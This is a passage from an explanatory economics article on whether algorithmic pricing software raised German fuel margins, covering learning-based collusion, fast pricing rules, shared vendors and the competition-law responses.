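In one such model, by Hansen, Misra and Pai, pricing programs estimate demand as if they had no competitors. If the prices of two stations happen to rise and fall together, neither station loses many customers when it raises its price, because its rival has become more expensive too. Each program then underestimates how much drivers care about price and raises its station's price further. The error grows as the programs collect more data.

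Banchio and Mantegazza describe another mechanism in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), which they call spontaneous coupling. Two programs without memory repeatedly choose between a high price and a low one. While both charge the low price, they earn little, and each lowers its estimate of that price's value until the high price looks better. If both switch at about the same time, they earn more. A program that later returns to the low price gains briefly, until the other follows and both estimates fall again. Prices can therefore stay above the competitive level much of the time, even though neither program punishes the other.

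High prices can also persist because programs stop searching too soon. In *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Q-learning firms lock in a supracompetitive price because they never learn how much they could earn by undercutting.

The late rise in German margins is therefore evidence against software that overcharged from the beginning, but not against every kind of faulty learning. The delay may even fit a simple, faulty program better than one that learns to punish rivals' price cuts. With about 3,300 price changes in a year, a program without memory could try each of 15 prices more than 200 times, while the Q-learning program in the main simulation could update each value in its table only about once.

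The other German results do not settle the matter. Coupling and the version of the Hansen model in which the programs' prices move together both require two programs, so both are consistent with the lack of a detectable change in markets where only one station adopted. Stations in markets with two adopters also became more likely to follow a rival's price cut, which a program that ignores rivals would not do. But a program that responds to a rival's current price might follow the cut simply to protect the station's profit.

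Dorner suggests a way to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition. A firm that responds to a rival's price cut by lowering its own price to the most profitable level is doing what any competitor would do. Only a cut below that level, which costs the firm money in the short run, is strong evidence of an attempt to collude. The German results on price matching are not detailed enough for this test.

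### How known fuel-pricing software works

PriceCast Fuel is the gasoline pricing software from a2i Systems. Alireza Derakhshan, Frodi Hammer and Yves Demazeau, who worked for the company, outlined it in *PriceCast Fuel* (2016). The design grew out of research that used similar software to track how children played on playgrounds and encourage them to move more.

The program repeatedly collects data, predicts results and sets a price to meet the station's goal. The table uses *PriceCast Fuel* and the account by Assad and colleagues to compare this program with the Q-learning programs in the main simulation.

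| | Q-learning | PriceCast Fuel |
|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | Long-run value of each price after each pair of past prices | How customers respond to prices and local conditions |
| Rivals | Learns from experience how they react | Uses their prices as data but does not explicitly model their behaviour |
| Experiments | Random prices, especially early on | None mentioned |
| Time horizon | All future profit, discounted | Unclear; one example predicts sales over 24 hours |
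| Goal | The firm's own profit | Set by the station, such as a higher gross margin without lower sales |

Assad and colleagues consider this design closer to passive learning. But they note that vendors could combine it with reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning, and that other vendors may already use such methods.

Managers may also influence prices. On its *PriceCast Fuel* page, A2i Systems now advertises options from fixed pricing to predictive models, with the final decision left to the operator. A rival product, PriceAdvantage, gives analysts the probability that a price change will meet a sales target, according to CSP Daily News' *3 Examples of Artificial Intelligence in Fuel Pricing*. But one vendor told customers that 80% to 90% of station owners do not interfere with its algorithm's default operation.

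A numerical example shows the reasoning behind Milgrom and Roberts's result on passive learners that maximise only their current profit. Suppose a station's most profitable margin is always 4 cents plus half of its rival's margin. If both stations start at a collusive 12 cents, each would earn more at 10. Once both are at 10, the most profitable margin is 9, then 8.5, and so on towards 8 cents, where neither can raise its current profit by changing. If they started below 8 cents, their margins would rise towards the same point. A program that maximises only current profit will not give up profit now to discipline its rival, so nothing stops the decline from 12. The result assumes that the program estimates its current profit correctly, which is why the Hansen model can end differently.

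Fast reactions could still soften competition between passive learners if the learners plan further ahead. Suppose a station sells 100 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents a litre and earns €8 an hour. If it cuts its price by 2 cents, its sales double and it earns €12 an hour until its rival matches the cut, then €6 an hour afterwards. Over a 12-hour day, the cut raises the station's profit only if the rival takes more than four hours to respond. If the rival responds within five minutes, the station earns about €23.50 less than it would have without the cut.

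A program that predicts profit over a whole day could learn from past sales that cutting prices doesn't raise profit, without learning to punish rivals that cut theirs. Germany's public price data let rivals respond almost at once, so Assad and colleagues think even passive learners could cooperate more there if they planned ahead. This could explain why margins rose only where both stations adopted pricing algorithms. It would not by itself explain why the rise took a year, though the programs may have needed that time to gather data on their rivals' faster responses.

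## Two explanations without self-taught collusion: fast pricing rules and shared vendors

Fast responses can keep prices high even if the pricing software doesn't learn. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) presents a model in which firms compete without colluding and prices still rise. The model relies on differences in pricing frequency (how often a firm can change its price) and on commitment (being tied for a time to a pricing rule that rivals can anticipate). German margins could also have risen because rival stations used a shared vendor, one software supplier that sets or recommends prices for several competing firms.

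### Why a faster rival can raise prices

Suppose that two firms have no costs, and that each sells a quantity equal to 1 − its own price + 0.5 × its rival's price. If the rival charges r, a firm that charges p earns p(1 − p + 0.5r). This profit is highest when

p = 0.5 + 0.25r

If the firms set their prices at the same time and cannot react to each other, both charge 0.667 and earn 0.444.

Now suppose one firm can change its price at any moment, while the other must keep its price for a week. The fast firm always charges 0.5 plus a quarter of the slow firm's price. The slow firm knows that if it cuts its price, the fast firm's price will fall too, so the cut will win fewer customers. Its profit is p(1.25 − 0.875p), which is highest at a price of 0.714. The fast firm responds with 0.679. Both firms earn more than before, with the fast one earning 0.460 and the slow one 0.446.

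The fast firm never gives up current profit to punish its rival, so this is not collusion. The effect gets smaller as the speed advantage gets smaller. If the fast firm can react only halfway through the week, the prices are 0.690 and 0.672.

### Evidence from online shops, and a stronger theory

The October 2021 draft of Brown and MacKay's paper describes hourly prices for allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them early every Sunday morning. The fastest retailers reacted quickly when slower ones changed their prices. Compared with the fastest retailer, the daily retailer charged about 10% more for the same products, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

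The model predicts that slower firms charge more. But the gap in the example is only 5%, so other differences between the retailers, such as customer loyalty, may explain part of the 30%. Brown and MacKay also fitted a version of the model to the retailers' prices and market shares. They estimated that the differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, compared with simultaneous pricing. These figures come from a simulation, so they depend on the model being right.

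Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, cite more direct evidence from gasoline. Byrne and coauthors studied a fuel retailer that, after a legal settlement, could no longer quickly observe and react to rivals' prices. They found that differences in pricing frequency raise prices.

The 2025 paper also shows that if the fast firm can commit to a rule over many periods, it can set a target price for its rival and immediately undercut any other price the rival charges. In the example, a rival that ignores the target earns at most 0.446, by charging 0.714. If the fast firm reacts instantly and cannot abandon its rule, it can therefore impose any pair of prices that earns the rival at least 0.446. The fast firm's best choice is about 0.97 for itself and 1.06 for the rival.

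The fast firm then earns about 0.546. If the firms colluded fully, both would charge 1 and earn 0.5, so the fast firm earns more than it would in a cartel, and consumers are slightly worse off. Brown and MacKay call this coercion. It works even if the rival cares only about current profit and doesn't know that the rule exists. A rival that experiments with its price will find that cuts win few customers because the fast firm's price also falls, so the rival will gradually charge more.

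### The German test

Assad and colleagues tested Brown and MacKay's model of pricing frequency in two-station markets where only one station had adopted pricing software. If the adopter had become the fast firm, its rival's margin should have risen. They found no significant change in the rival's margin and concluded that the model did not seem to apply.

The estimates are too imprecise to support that conclusion. In the example, the average margin rises by 4.5% when one firm becomes fast, which would be about 0.4 cents per litre in Germany. The draft's 95% interval for markets with one adopter, −2.4 to +0.8 cents, includes an effect of this size.

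The true effect may also have been smaller, because stations with a structural break in reaction time still took 54 minutes on average to respond, only about ten minutes less than before. That gave them little advantage over a rival with an attentive manager. The model requires a clear difference in speed, and few German markets may have had one.

The data are more informative about coercion. With instant reactions and full commitment, a single adopter in the example would raise the average margin by about 52%, or more than 4 cents. That is far outside the interval, but a weaker form of coercion could still fit the data.

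### When both stations use pricing rules

The theory predicts something different for markets where both stations automate their prices. Brown and MacKay suggest that the German increase may have come either from collusion or from both stations committing to pricing rules.

If both firms in the example program their software to charge 0.5 plus a quarter of the rival's price, prices settle at 0.667. But a firm that knows its rival's rule would earn more by charging 0.714, as the slow firm did, so these rules are not an equilibrium.

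Suppose instead that each firm charges 0.4 plus half of its rival's price. Prices settle at 0.8, which is 20% above the competitive level. If one firm cuts its price by 0.1, its rival's price falls by 0.05 and its own profit falls from 0.480 to 0.473. Raising its price would also lower its profit. Neither firm can gain by changing its rule, even though the rules have no memory and include no punishment beyond the automatic response.

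Rules that respond more strongly can support higher prices. The draft estimates a 38% increase in margins in markets where both stations adopted. To produce that increase, each rule in the example would have to pass on about 83% of a change in the rival's price. With badly chosen rules, prices may never settle. On Amazon, one seller priced a book at 0.9983 times a rival's price, while the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, until the book's price reached nearly $24 million.

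The theory that both stations use fast pricing rules fits the German results fairly well. It can explain a large increase in margins that appears only when both stations adopt algorithmic pricing. It also requires stations to follow each other's price cuts, which adopters became more likely to do. They did not become more likely to follow price increases, but following cuts is enough to discourage undercutting. The theory does not explain why margins would take a year to rise, unless managers spent that time adjusting their rules. It is also hard to refute, since different rules can support almost any price between the competitive and monopoly levels.

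Germany has since passed a law that lets stations raise prices only once a day, at noon, according to *Tackling High Fuel Prices* (Rengier and Preetz, 2026). By early 2024, stations were changing their prices about 18 times a day, up from four or five a decade earlier, according to cartel office figures reported by PYMNTS, a business news site. The consumer service Mehr-Tanken found that 2,995 of 15,240 stations had broken the new rule, according to DPA's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* (2026).

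The law does not limit price cuts, so software can still match a rival's cut within minutes. A station that cuts its price must wait until noon to raise it again, which makes undercutting riskier. The law may therefore do little to weaken pricing rules that keep prices high. Comparing price records from before and after the change could test this.

### How a shared vendor could raise prices

A vendor could collect prices, sales and costs from competing clients and use the pooled data to coordinate what they charge. Competition lawyers call coordination between rivals through a common supplier hub-and-spoke collusion. Something similar may happen in online advertising, where Decarolis and Rovigatti found that advertisers paid less when they bid through common intermediaries.

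A vendor could also soften competition without passing information between clients. If it sells the same pricing rule to many firms, its clients will sometimes compete against each other, and the vendor can design the rule with that in mind. Joseph Harrington, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, has studied this possibility in several models. In each model, the software is useful to firms because it can adjust prices to changes in demand that they cannot track on their own.

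Harrington (2020), in *Third Party Pricing Algorithms and the Intensity of Competition*, assumes that the vendor wants its rule to earn as much as possible for the firms that adopt it. The rule cannot depend on whether the rival is also a client. The vendor therefore chooses the price that maximises

(1 − β) × profit against a non-adopter + β × profit against the same rule

Here β is the probability that both firms have the rule, given that at least one does. A high price does well against a rival that charges the same and badly against one that undercuts it, so the vendor sets a higher price when β is larger. In the example with β at 0.5, an adopter charges 0.783 on average and a non-adopter charges 0.696. Both prices are above 0.667, so the vendor's design harms competition even when only one firm adopts the rule.

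This result is hard to reconcile with the German estimates. The adopter charges the same price whether or not its rival adopts, and a non-adopter also raises its price, but by less. In the example, the average price therefore rises 62.5% as much with one adopter as with two. This share is always between half and three-quarters, however strongly customers respond to the rival's price.

Under the model, the draft's estimated increase of 3.2 cents with two adopters implies an increase of 2 cents with one, but the estimate for one adopter was −0.8 cents. The gap is about two and a half standard errors if the two estimates are independent. The model fits better if the true increase with two adopters was near the bottom of the estimate's confidence interval.

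Harrington reaches a different conclusion about average prices in a later paper, *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (2022). In its model, firms decide whether to buy the software, and the vendor maximises its income from fees. A firm will pay only for the extra profit that the software brings. If the vendor set a rule that charged more on average, a firm could profit by going without the software and undercutting a rival that used it, so demand for the software would fall.

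The vendor instead makes prices respond more strongly to demand. When demand varies enough, average prices do not rise, but consumers still lose because prices are highest when they want to buy most. Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, also find no increase in the average price when clients can ignore the software's recommendations and the vendor can drop clients that ignore them. This kind of vendor pricing could not explain the rise in average German margins.

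*An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington, 2024) extends the analysis to many firms and compares firms that buy the algorithm independently with firms that agree to adopt it together. Under an agreement, the vendor maximises the adopters' joint profit, as a cartel manager would. The table applies Harrington's formulas to the demand in the example, where "rival's price" now means the average price of the other firms.

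| Share of firms adopting | Average price, independent adoption | Adopters' average price, coordinated adoption | Non-adopters' price, coordinated adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.667 | 0.780 | 0.683 |
| All | 0.667 | 1.000 | none |

Harrington proposes that if adopters' prices rise with the share of adopters, courts should treat this as evidence of an agreement. He discloses that a defendant in litigation over hotel pricing retained him after he began the study.

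German margins rose only in markets where every station adopted algorithmic pricing, which resembles the case where a shared vendor coordinates prices. But the test applies to firms that are known to share a vendor. Autonomous collusion could produce the same pattern, and so could automatic rules from two different vendors.

Apartment rents show signs of both effects found in Harrington's models. He reports that Calder-Wang and Kim found buildings with pricing software charged more than other buildings during booms and less during busts. They also found that wider use of the software can raise rents in buildings with and without it.

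### Who supplied the German stations

Assad and colleagues did not observe which software any station used, so they could not tell whether rivals shared a vendor. Most vendors are private companies that keep their customer lists secret, and the researchers found no way to estimate the vendors' market shares.

Information about vendors in Germany comes mainly from marketing material. The 2017 issue of *Tankstop* that advertised software from a2i Systems also named a support partner, WEAT, which provided payment systems to several German fuel brands. Another vendor, Kalibrate, had contracts with the brands Orlen and Tamoil/HEM. These contracts do not show when individual stations began using algorithmic pricing, or whether their local rivals used the same product.

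Harrington's 2024 paper nevertheless presents the gasoline study as evidence of harm from a common vendor. It assumes that German stations widely adopted a2i's software, which a2i denies. The trade advertising gives some reason to doubt the denial, but it shows only that someone offered the software for sale.

The census of pricing software that Clark and Ershov propose could settle much of this by letting researchers compare markets where competing stations use the same product with markets where they use different ones. If margins rose equally in both, a shared vendor could not be the main cause. If they rose only where stations shared a vendor, autonomous collusion between separate programs would be a much less likely explanation.

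### Why the cause matters in law

Competition law mainly targets agreements between firms, not high prices. When programs separately learn to collude, there is no agreement, and Clark and Ershov note that a firm that independently decides to adopt pricing software would not break the law in most countries. Fast pricing rules are even harder to challenge because they can raise prices without any collusion. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) therefore argues that policy on pricing algorithms should address more than collusion.

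When rivals use the same vendor, authorities can look for an agreement in the vendor's contracts and messages with clients. But rivals do not break the law merely by buying the same product. The US Department of Justice has taken the view that competitors who unknowingly buy identical pricing software are unlikely to be liable, even if the software aligns their prices. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the federal government, suggested in 2018 that the law might need to cover software suppliers if evidence of harm emerged.

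In a 2020 paper, Harrington suggests barring competitors in the same market from using the same vendor's algorithm. The vendor would then have no reason to make its rule less competitive. But if there were only one vendor, the ban would let only one firm in each market use the software to respond to changes in demand.

In the United States, plaintiffs have brought such claims against RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software to landlords. A complaint filed in October 2022 alleges that RealPage and landlords agreed to set rents through the company's software and to stagger lease renewals to keep too many apartments from becoming available at once. Harrington wrote in July 2024 that the courts had not yet evaluated these claims. By December 2025, several cities had restricted the use of rent-setting software, according to Harrington and Ortner.
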